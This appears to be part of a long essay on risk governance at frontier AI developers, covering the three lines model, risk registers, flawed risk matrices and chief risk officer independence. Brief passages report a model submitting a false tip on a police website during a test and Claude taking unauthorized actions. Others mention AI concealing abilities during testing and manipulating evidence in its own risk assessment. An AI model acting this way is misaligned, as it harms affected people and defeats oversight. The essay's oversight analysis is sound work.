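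Internal auditors, the third line, would be unlikely to find the tip by reading a sample of transcripts. If one run in 100,000 ended in a false submission, an auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. A better audit would plant fifty invented cases in the logs, then count how many the monitoring software caught and measure how long staff took to act. If the auditors had done this in the spring, the board could have known about the weakness before the model reached the police site. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case described in its October report. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew those cases, so an auditor would want to try new ones.

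For every incident, the board needs to know the date the company found it and the date it told the people affected. Fortune gives only the second date for the Philadelphia tip. If Anthropic found the tip in early October, it was slow to detect it but then warned the police quickly. If it found the tip in August, detection was reasonably fast and the failure was the delay in deciding to tell anyone. Each case would need a different fix, and a different line would be responsible for it.

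Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its transcripts, because otherwise it would have had nothing to report. But Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the false tip was an isolated event or one of many.

### Objections to the fit

Critics can reasonably doubt that a structure from banking suits a research organisation that changes so quickly. An audit plan often covers a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. Campos and colleagues answer that most of the work can be done before the final training run. A developer can decide how much risk it will accept, work out how the model could cause harm, predict its abilities from smaller models and prepare safeguards. Measurement and open-ended red teaming come later. Doing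 the other work early moves the hard arguments away from the release date, when commercial pressure is greatest.

The answer works for predicted risks but helps less with unexpected ones. The Philadelphia tip, for example, came out of a test, when there was no release to delay. Fast work is a reason to automate first line controls and have the other two lines check the automation, rather than do without them.

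AI developers also have little data on past losses. A bank can estimate defaults from thousands of old loans, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics. Stelling and colleagues argue that older industries improved by learning from accidents, and that this may be impossible where the harm is irreversible or global. They add that an AI system might conceal dangerous abilities during testing.

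A company can still decide who owns a risk without knowing its probability, and near misses provide some data. The false tip showed how a model behaved with access to real forms, but almost nothing about biological weapons. For the worst risks, the second line has to challenge the reasoning and tests behind a decision because it has no loss figures to check them against.

The second line needs expertise to challenge the first, and most of the experts are building the models or the safeguards. Safety researchers who join the second line may end up judging their own work, but if they stay out, as Schuett prefers, the risk team may not understand what it is supposed to challenge. The IIA's 2020 text would let a company combine first- and second-line roles, while Campos and colleagues want the people who advise on a risk decision to be separate from those who make it.

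A workable compromise is to separate people by project. A researcher who built the safeguards for one model could test the safeguards of another. The CRO would decide who tests what, and the auditors would check that nobody reviews their own work. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the researchers would still share one, because they work for the same company and may own its shares.

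Founder control is the hardest objection to answer. The three lines all lead to the board, and Schuett's argument depends on the board's power to replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. If the chief executive is a founder who controls the votes that elect the directors, a CRO who escalates a concern is appealing to people the founder can remove. A defender could reply that such a founder can also resist investors who want a faster release, and that some companies have a separate body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a role similar to a board's. The reply is fair, but it makes safety depend on the founder's character or the separate body's powers, because staff in the three lines can warn such a founder but can't overrule one.

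The last objection is that extra layers of oversight slow a company and its research. Schuett acknowledges this complaint, though he would accept duplicated work where the risks are catastrophic. Anthropic's response to its incidents gives some idea of how safety measures can disrupt research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before they could return to their usual roles. In October the company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that the new monitoring worked reliably.

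Those losses came from controls Anthropic added after the incidents, so they don't show that early oversight is burdensome. Blocking the final click on strangers' forms in July would have hindered the researchers very little. The October shutdown also stopped tests that needed the live web to measure how Claude handles real tasks, so the company lost information about its model's behaviour as well as the researchers' time.

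## Risk registers, limits, indicators and heat maps

People in the three lines need to agree on what a risk is, how large it is and who is dealing with it before they can argue about it usefully. A company records this information in a risk register, a regularly updated list with one entry for each risk, and uses the entries to set limits and warning signs. Many companies also plot their risks on a coloured grid of likelihood and severity, known as a risk matrix or heat map. This is the least reliable of these tools, especially for harms that are rare but extremely severe.

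### One entry: theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer record each risk's owner, its level before and after controls, the indicators that track it, and a plan with deadlines and resources. The entry below is for an imaginary developer, and all its figures are illustrative.

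| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An outsider copies the weights of the company's most capable model |
| Causes | Stolen staff passwords, a bribed employee, or a flaw in a supplier's software |
| Consequence | The thief uses the model for cyberattacks that cost other people at least $1 billion |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure |
| Inherent rating | 20% chance of theft a year, and a 5% chance that a theft leads to the consequence: 1% a year |
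| Controls | Two people must approve any access, the servers limit how fast data can leave, and software flags unusual copying. Together these stop 95% of thefts |
| Residual rating | 1% chance of theft a year, and the same 5% chance of the consequence: 0.05% a year |
| Action | Halve the chance of theft by 30 June, with eight engineers and $15 million |

Each event in a risk register has to be narrow enough for one person to manage. For example, the head of infrastructure can be accountable for who is able to copy the model weights, but nobody could usefully own all of "cybersecurity".

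The two ratings differ by a factor of 20, so the company relies heavily on its controls. If all three controls depend on the same login system, one flaw in that system could raise the risk most of the way back to 1%.

The consequence row determines whom the entry protects. If the company had written "loss of research worth $2 billion" there, it would rate a theft by its own losses, and the rating might stay the same even after the model had become four times as useful to criminals.

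Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should document the assumptions behind each entry and keep a history of changes. An auditor could then see that somebody had cut a figure from 5% to 2% in the week before a release, and ask why.

### From an appetite to trigger values

The developer's board might state its risk appetite this way: "We accept commercial risk to build more capable models, but we will delay a model before we expose the public to a serious risk of large-scale harm." Few people would object to this statement, because it doesn't define "serious".

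A risk tolerance is a measurable limit on how much risk a company will accept. Suppose the board decides that the chance of stolen model weights causing $1 billion of damage to other people must not exceed 0.1% a year. If the current chance is 0.05%, it is within the limit.

Nobody can observe a probability of 0.05%, so the company needs proxy measurements. A key risk indicator (KRI) tracks the level of the risk, which here could be measured by the share of a private set of hacking tasks that the model completes. A key control indicator (KCI) tracks how well the controls work, which could be measured by the share of simulated thefts they stop.

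Suppose experts estimate that once a model completes half of the hacking tasks, a thief would have a 20% chance of causing the damage, up from 5%. With the same security, the risk becomes 1% times 20%, or 0.2% a year, which is twice the tolerance. To get back to 0.1%, the company has to cut the chance of theft to 0.5% a year. Since the inherent chance of theft is 20%, its controls must now stop 97.5% of thefts.

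This gives the company a rule that if the model completes 50% of the hacking tasks, the controls must stop at least 97.5% of simulated thefts. Both figures are illustrative. A warning when the model completes 40% of the tasks would give the engineers time to improve the security.

Campos and colleagues recommend pairing the indicators like this. They point out that fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. They want developers that can't meet the required KCI to pause development. Their fictional example combines a score of 60% on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, with a defined level of security and a limit of 1% a year on the risk of $500 million in damage.

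The 97.5% target is hard to verify. Suppose the company hires hackers to attempt 40 thefts and passes the test if at most one succeeds. Controls that stop only 95% of thefts would pass about 40% of the time. To be 95% confident that the controls meet the target, the company would need about 120 attempts with no successes. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods those hackers tried.

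A limit also protects nobody if people can cross it and carry on, as JPMorgan's traders did repeatedly in 2012.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The developer now has two kinds of limit. The 0.1% is a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. The 50% score is a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare these with compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. Compute is easy to measure but indicates little about how dangerous a model is, so they would use it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

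Harm to society is the ultimate concern, and only a risk threshold addresses it directly. But a company can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first set risk thresholds, work out how a model could cause the harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high, and then rely mainly on that capability threshold. They found that developers had mostly chosen thresholds by considering whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely that harm was.

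Risk thresholds let a company compare the risks of a cyberattack and a biological weapon in the same units, so it can spend its safety budget where the money reduces harm the most. They also commit the company to a limit before it knows how large its risk is. Without that commitment, executives who learn that the risk is 0.2% have a strong incentive to decide that 0.2% is fine.

But the same incentive then applies to the estimate. In the example, a manager who persuades the experts to write 8% instead of 20% brings the risk down to 0.08%, and the new security work is no longer necessary. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using outside assessors, or separate assessors for each step towards the harm. They also accept that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, partly because nobody fully understands why the systems fail. So they want risk thresholds to inform decisions,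 not settle them. For example, a company that crosses a threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Older industries offer differing precedents for the level of acceptable risk. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

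How broadly an organisation defines a risk matters as much as the limit it sets. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer could do the reverse. If it splits a single theft entry with a tolerance of 0.1% into separate entries for hackers, insiders and suppliers, and gives each the same tolerance, it triples the risk it accepts without raising any individual limit.

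### What developers publish in 2026

Ziosi and colleagues reported in April 2026 that developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds. In their December 2025 ratings, Stelling and colleagues found no published probability or severity scores.

Many developers also report marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. This can be sensible, since a model that repeats what is in any library adds little danger. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including their own previous models and those of competitors. If a company compares each new model with its last one and accepts a 10% increase in risk every time, the risk after ten models is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

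Anthropic has changed its approach the most visibly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced this policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a chapter on Risk Reports and moves the notes on the old safety levels to an appendix.

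In the first of these reports, Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given what the models can do and the measures already in place. This assessment corresponds to the residual rating in a risk register. The report also has an appendix on the security of model weights. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power since 29 April to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

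Such a report can be more informative than a list of capability thresholds because it assesses the model and its safeguards together. But readers can hold a company to its judgement only if they also know what level of risk would have made it stop.

### A five-by-five matrix

A company with 200 register entries needs a way to decide which to discuss first, and many companies use a risk matrix. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express their risk estimates as a matrix.

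In the illustrative matrix below, the rows show the annual chance of an event and the columns show the number of deaths it would cause. Each row and column has a score from 1 to 5, and the company multiplies the two scores. Products up to 4 are green, 5 to 12 are yellow, and 15 or more are red.

| Chance per year | Up to 1 death (1) | 2–10 deaths (2) | 11–100 deaths (3) | 101–1,000 deaths (4) | Over 1,000 deaths (5) |
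|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% (5) | 5 yellow | 10 yellow | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 20–50% (4) | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| 5–20% (3) | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 1–5% (2) | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
| Under 1% (1) | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 yellow |

The bottom right cell contains both a 0.9% chance of just over 1,000 deaths, which is about 9 expected deaths a year, and a 0.9% chance of a billion deaths, which is 9 million. Both risks are yellow with a score of 5, so a risk manager who looks only at the matrix can't tell them apart. This problem is known as range compression. If an event would kill exactly 1,000 people, one more death turns it from green to yellow, and it stays yellow even if the toll rises to a billion.

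The threshold for the top severity category is often low because companies design the scale around their own finances. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel criticised the oil industry's use of risk matrices in a 2014 paper. A summary of the paper in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, describes a scale on which any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the Macondo blowout, would get the same score. An AI developer could not use such a scale to distinguish a bad financial quarter from a disaster for the public.

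Multiplying the scores makes matters worse. The scores are ranks, like places in a race, and the runner who comes second doesn't take twice as long as the winner. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication has no defined meaning for such numbers. In the matrix above, a 60% chance of one death (5 × 1) gets the same score as a 0.9% chance of a billion deaths (1 × 5).

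The ranking can even depend on whether a company uses high or low scores for its worst risks. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 papers that recommended matrices, and in five of them a low score meant a worse risk. If a company uses five-point scales on which high scores are worse, a risk with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1 scores 5, and a risk with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3 scores 6, so the second ranks as worse. If the company numbers the same categories in the opposite direction, the scores become 5 and 12. Low scores are now worse, so the first risk ranks as worse, although neither risk has changed. According to JPT, the researchers also found that small changes to the category boundaries could greatly change the ranking.

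### Cox's conditions

Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, asked what a matrix would have to look like to agree with the underlying numbers. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, takes risk to be likelihood multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
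- Betweenness: if likelihood and severity rise together, a risk can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: as far as possible, risks of equal size have the same colour. Perfect agreement is impossible, so Cox requires this only for red and green.

The matrix above fails weak consistency, the mildest condition. A 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths (9 expected deaths) is green, while a 55% chance of 11 deaths (about 6 expected deaths) is red. The company could fix this by turning the green cell for 101–1,000 deaths yellow. Most of the papers Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined also contained inconsistently coloured matrices.

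Cox proved that under weak consistency a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose the cell for a 20–50% chance of 11–100 deaths were green and its neighbour for 101–1,000 deaths were red. A 45% chance of 95 deaths would be green, with about 43 expected deaths, while a 25% chance of 105 deaths would be red, with only about 26. Such reversals occur at any shared edge, because a higher likelihood on the green side can outweigh a slightly higher severity on the red side. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

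If a matrix meets all three conditions and its scales run from 0 to 1, its left column and bottom row must be green, and the column and row next to them can't contain any red. A three-colour, three-by-three matrix therefore has exactly one valid colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with four red cells.

A green bottom row makes sense when severity has a maximum, because a tiny chance of a limited harm is a small risk. But a category like "over 1,000 deaths" has no upper limit. The bottom right cell then can't be red, because it contains risks close to zero, and it can't be green, because it also contains risks larger than some red ones. Yellow is the only logically acceptable colour, but it gives the board almost no information about the cell that matters most for an AI developer.

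Even well-built risk matrices can't distinguish between many risks. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

### When a matrix does worse than a coin

Cox's most damaging result applies when more severe risks are less likely. Many companies face this pattern because small accidents happen often and good management makes large ones rare.

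A simple risk matrix might have two rows and two columns. Likelihood runs from 0 to 100% and is high above 50%. Severity runs from $0 to $1 billion and is high above $500 million. A risk is red if it is high on both scales, yellow if it is high on one, and green if it is low on both. A company's risks might all lie on a straight line that falls from a likelihood of 75% at $0 to a likelihood of 0% at $750 million.

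- A 10% chance of losing $650 million is yellow. The expected loss is $65 million.
- A 70% chance of losing $50 million is yellow. The expected loss is $35 million.
- A 35% chance of losing $400 million is green. The expected loss is $140 million.

The green risk is more than twice as large as either yellow one. Every green risk on the line has an expected loss of at least $125 million, and every yellow risk has less. A manager who relies on the colours to compare a yellow risk with a green one on the line will therefore always be wrong, which is worse than choosing at random.

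That line is an artificial case. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested how much the problem matters in practice, using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's case requires, yet the matrix put the risks in roughly the right order, with every yellow risk larger than every green one. The error appeared only after they added four invented infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated yellow although their estimated risk was far below that of a green one.

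Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that people should keep using risk matrices, but only to inform decisions. They showed that a negative correlation doesn't always ruin a matrix. Their result is less reassuring for AI, because their data contained no high risks after years of work on blood safety, and the risks rated green still differed by a factor of 1,000.

Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a US military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour is rated medium, and a leak of ten pounds once a week is rated high, even though the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. An AI developer could make the same mistake by underrating a minor misuse that its customers repeat thousands of times a day.

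### The case for keeping matrices

People who use matrices at work mostly defend them as a way to start a conversation. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) says matrices keep a workshop on track and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. For example, the developer's head of infrastructure might put theft of the weights in the "under 1%" row while a security engineer puts it in the "5–20%" row, and it's valuable to find out why they disagree. *Simplistic Yet Insightful Way to Present Operational Risks*, a 2017 conference paper, recommends showing likelihood as a range in the matrix so that such disagreements stay visible.

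When oil industry practitioners made a similar argument to Bratvold, he replied that matrices "mean we are having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. He has a point if the group spends an hour debating whether a risk is a 3 or a 4 instead of discussing what a thief could do with the model weights and how anyone would notice the theft.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) used two randomised experiments with 2,699 people to test whether matrices communicate risk well. A matrix wasn't always better than a short text. People understood the matrix better when its labels grew at the same rate as the risks, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the research, people using a common type of matrix got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. People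 also preferred to move a risk across a colour boundary, and the most numerate were the most likely to do so.

These experiments tested members of the public, not whether a matrix improves discussion among experts, so they don't rule out the defence that matrices are useful in workshops. A matrix can help a group decide what to discuss, but it can't justify a decision to release a model or to leave a yellow risk alone.

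### Curves, bow-ties and scenario models

A frequency-severity curve avoids categories altogether. The horizontal axis gives the size of a loss, and the curve gives the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. The company draws its limits on the same chart and looks for places where the curve rises above them. For the stolen weights, it might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

| Damage to other people | Estimated chance per year | Limit |
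|---|---|---|
| At least $100 million | 0.5% | 1% |
| At least $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| At least $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The risk meets the board's original tolerance at $1 billion but breaks the limit at $10 billion. The company would have missed this if it had checked only the tolerance or used a matrix with a top category of "over $1 billion". However, such charts usually need logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the value, and these are harder to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary ones.

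A bow-tie diagram puts the event, here the theft of a model, in the middle. The causes go on the left, each with the controls that should block it, and the consequences go on the right, with the measures that could limit them. The rule that two people must approve access would appear next to both stolen passwords and a bribed employee, so the diagram shows how much depends on it. The right side would be nearly empty, because after a theft the company can warn the authorities and likely targets but can't switch off a model running on somebody else's computers. That is a strong argument for spending most of the money on prevention.

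To estimate the size of a risk, which a bow-tie doesn't give, a company needs a quantitative scenario model. This breaks the path to harm into steps and estimates each one. Ziosi and colleagues describe several recent attempts to build such models for AI. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at the hardest steps of a cyberattack. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted methods from aerospace and nuclear safety. Murray and colleagues proposed a procedure that starts with a representative scenario, such as criminals attacking small businesses with ransomware, and breaks it into steps. They estimate the harm without AI, use test scores to judge how much AI changes each step, and combine the results. Barrett and colleagues applied this approach in nine models of cybersecurity risk.

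The main weakness of risk estimates for AI is their inputs. Data on past harms is so scarce that researchers may have to rely on expert judgment, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the limits of using it for AI are not well understood. There is also no established way to combine test scores, incident reports and usage data in one model.

The register entry gave a 1% chance of theft and a 5% chance of serious damage after a theft. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that the chance of theft is between 0.3% and 3%, and equally sure that the chance of serious damage after a theft is between 1% and 25%. Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.003% a year, and multiplying the two high ends gives 0.75%. The high result is 250 times the low one, and the tolerance of 0.1% lies between them.

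A Monte Carlo simulation makes better use of the ranges by drawing a value from each, multiplying them, and repeating this thousands of times. If values cluster around the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and the two inputs are independent, about 27% of the results exceed the tolerance. The median result is still about 0.05%, but a few high results pull the average up to almost 0.1%. The average is the better estimate of the overall chance of harm, so the company is almost at its limit, although the register shows the risk at only half that level.

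The experts may have guessed the ranges, and Ziosi and colleagues note that quantitative scores in general can hide uncertainty and seem more exact than they are. But a manager who puts the theft in a yellow cell relies on the same guesses without writing them down. Writing down the ranges lets the risk function challenge each one and find out which matters most. In this example, about two-thirds of the spread comes from uncertainty about what a thief could do with the model, so the developer would learn more from better tests of that than from another estimate of how often thieves succeed.

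## The second line: chief risk officers and their independence

The people who supply the figures in a risk register usually also have a product to launch, so someone else has to challenge those figures. In the three lines model, this is the job of the second line and its chief risk officer (CRO). A CRO's effectiveness depends on what they can do when a decision is close and on the personal consequences they face for objecting.

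### What a CRO does in a decision

Suppose the imaginary developer in the weight-theft example has trained a model that completes 52% of the private hacking tasks. Under the company's own rule, its controls must now stop at least 97.5% of simulated thefts, but they stop only 95%. The head of research wants to launch the model on Monday and improve the security over the next three months. The alternative is to keep the model on an isolated system until the security is ready.

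The chief risk officer (CRO) needs to see the actual test results to challenge them. If the CRO is told only that security testing is "substantially complete", and not the 95% result, there is nothing specific to question. With the result itself, the CRO can ask, for example, who chose the simulated thefts, or whether the model would score 60% with more attempts. If the head of research still wants to launch, the CRO can escalate the disagreement to the chief executive and then to the board. Some companies also give the CRO a veto.

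The practical difference between escalation and a veto is often timing. If a model launches on Monday and the board meets on Thursday, customers will have been using it for three days before the directors hear the CRO's objection. A veto would prevent this, but the head of research may then treat the CRO's approval as a reason to stop worrying about the risk. A temporary hold on the launch until the board decides would largely avoid both problems.

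A CRO also needs enough independence and resources for their objections to carry weight. If the CRO reports to the head of research, the head of research can soften an objection before it goes any higher. The CRO also needs a budget, and at an AI developer much of it has to go to computing power, since a risk team that can't run the model has to rely on other people's results. According to Fortune, OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, the computing power it had promised. A bonus for launching on time gives the CRO a reason to keep quiet about risks, and a CRO whom the chief executive can dismiss at will has reason to be careful about what they say.

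### Regulation YY

US rules settle some of these points for large banking groups. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, added risk management requirements to its Regulation YY under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed after the financial crisis. A 2019 revision set the threshold for having a CRO at $100 billion in assets for US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. The regulation covers the CRO's qualifications, duties, reporting line and pay:

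- The CRO must have experience in managing risk at large, complex financial firms.
- The CRO oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits, checks that the company stays within them, and oversees the testing of controls.
- The CRO reports weaknesses in risk management and emerging risks to the board's risk committee, and is responsible for resolving the weaknesses promptly.
- The CRO reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive.
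- The CRO's pay and other incentives must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks.

The most useful part of the arrangement is that the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board. The officer can take objections to the board when the chief executive wants a launch, and reporting to the chief executive makes it more likely that the officer hears about decisions before managers make them.

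The regulation gives the CRO no veto or guaranteed budget, and it doesn't require the board to approve the CRO's dismissal, although the OCC's guidelines do for the banks they cover. Its rule on CRO pay states an aim but doesn't ban shares or bonuses. Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for about eight months in 2022, despite the requirement to have one. But the Federal Reserve's examiners can at least ask for the reporting lines and the committee's minutes, and can press a bank to fix any problems they find.

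Regulation YY also serves Congress's aim of protecting the financial system from the failure of a large bank, so a CRO who keeps the bank solvent does much of what the public needs. An AI developer's solvency protects the public much less, so applying the same regulation to AI developers would not settle whose losses the CRO should count.

### The nearest equivalents at AI developers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, and makes sure the work it requires has enough resources. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy.

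Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that, along with the internal feedback, so the directors can read the staff's criticisms directly.

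This officer owns risk and also challenges it. If both signatures are necessary, the officer has something close to a veto, which is more than Regulation YY gives a bank's CRO. The policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the two signatories. An officer who has approved a launch also has a reason to defend it later. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A bank would break the OCC's rules if it put its head of lending in charge of independent risk management.

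The policy's governance section also sets no conditions for the officer's pay, shareholding, reporting line or dismissal. Anthropic is much stricter about the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. If a shareholding could bias a reviewer, it could presumably also bias the person who approves the report.

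Anthropic partly compensates with other ways for problems to surface. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the officer, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient has to be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, so many informed people have a chance to notice a mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help an engineer who is worried but unsure.

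OpenAI gives the comparable work to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this cross-functional group of company leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. It judges whether existing safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reports. In practice, the chief executive or a delegate decides, under the oversight of a board committee.

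The Safety Advisory Group therefore challenges risk without owning it, which is closer to the textbook second line than Anthropic's officer is. Its weakness is that its members are company leaders with other responsibilities, and some could be advising on work their own departments want to release. The arrangement may also change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, in a separate document on how it complies with new laws. By August it was rewriting that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

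Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer leads an office that writes the company's internal rules for AI and reviews its sensitive uses. Product teams apply the rules and stay responsible for what they build, so the officer mainly challenges their work. Under Microsoft's February 2025 frontier framework, executives make the final deployment decision after seeing the risk assessments.

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, named a risk committee in its own framework that month. The committee is called the Frontier AI Governance Board, but its members are managers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They too challenge risk, by reviewing safety protocols, risk assessments and decisions to escalate. Judging by their titles, none of the four runs research or sales, so they have more distance from the launch than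 a committee of research leaders would, although they may find it harder to tell whether a technical claim is right.

### How a second line loses its independence

Capture, an idea from the study of government regulators, occurs when people who are supposed to check a group begin to serve its interests. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak described a subtler version that requires no bribery, in which regulators adopt bankers' views because they identify with bankers, respect their status and know them socially. A CRO is more exposed to capture than a regulator because the company being checked also pays the CRO's salary.

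Share ownership is the most obvious threat to a CRO's independence. If the imaginary developer's CRO owns $20 million of its stock and a three-month delay would reduce the share price by 2%, the delay would cost the CRO $400,000. Launching with the weaker security carries a 0.2% yearly risk of a damaging theft, or about 0.05% over the three months. Even if the theft made the shares worthless, the CRO's expected loss would be only $10,000, which leaves out the harm to everyone else.

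Share ownership does make the CRO care about the company's survival, but the example already accounts for that, and the delay still costs the CRO 40 times as much. A company could pay its CRO in cash, or have the CRO sell any shares on taking the job. Neither would be expensive for a company of this kind, so it is reasonable to ask a developer that says its risk function is independent to do one or the other.

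Career concerns can gradually weaken the second line's independence. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a safety researcher's next employer is likely to be a competitor. That company's head of research will have a say in the hiring, and a reputation for blocking launches may not help. This could change if regulators or insurers began to ask who had signed off on a model, because employers would then place more value on a chief risk officer known for saying no.

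A CRO with no shares and no ambition can still lose independence by relying on the first line for information. In a test of a model's hacking ability, for example, the research team picks the tasks, decides how many attempts the model gets and writes up the score. A risk team with its own computing budget could rerun a sample of the tests and read the logs. AI developers face a further difficulty because a model may do much of the analysis behind its own risk assessment. Anthropic's policy recognises this for highly capable models and recommends treating the evidence as something the AI systems themselves could manipulate.

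Shared beliefs are harder to deal with, partly because they may be true. In the same policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An officer who accepts this has a reason to approve almost any model that a competitor could soon match. Changing the officer's pay or reporting line would make no difference, because the officer sincerely believes the argument. As a safeguard, Anthropic requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if the comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This works only if some of the people approving the report are prepared to doubt the argument.

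### OpenAI's safety organisation in 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 bear on most of these routes, although outsiders know more about the reporting lines than about the reasons for them. In July, Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. According to aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen.

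OpenAI's safety teams were only partly a second line, so the comparison with a bank that puts its risk function under the head of lending only partly holds. Heidecke's work covered model alignment, the reward systems used in training, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Training a model to behave well is first line work, and the people who do it can reasonably report to research. Judging whether the finished model is too dangerous to launch is second line work, but after the merger the people who did it were in the same chain of command as the people building the model.

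Chen defended the change. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes him as wanting safety work integrated with model development and involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument for this is good. A safety researcher who sees the training plan can point out that a reward will teach the model to cheat while the reward still takes only an afternoon to change. A separate reviewer might discover the cheating a week before launch, when fixing it requires another training run. Much of the necessary knowledge also isn't written down, and people learn it by working next to those who have it.

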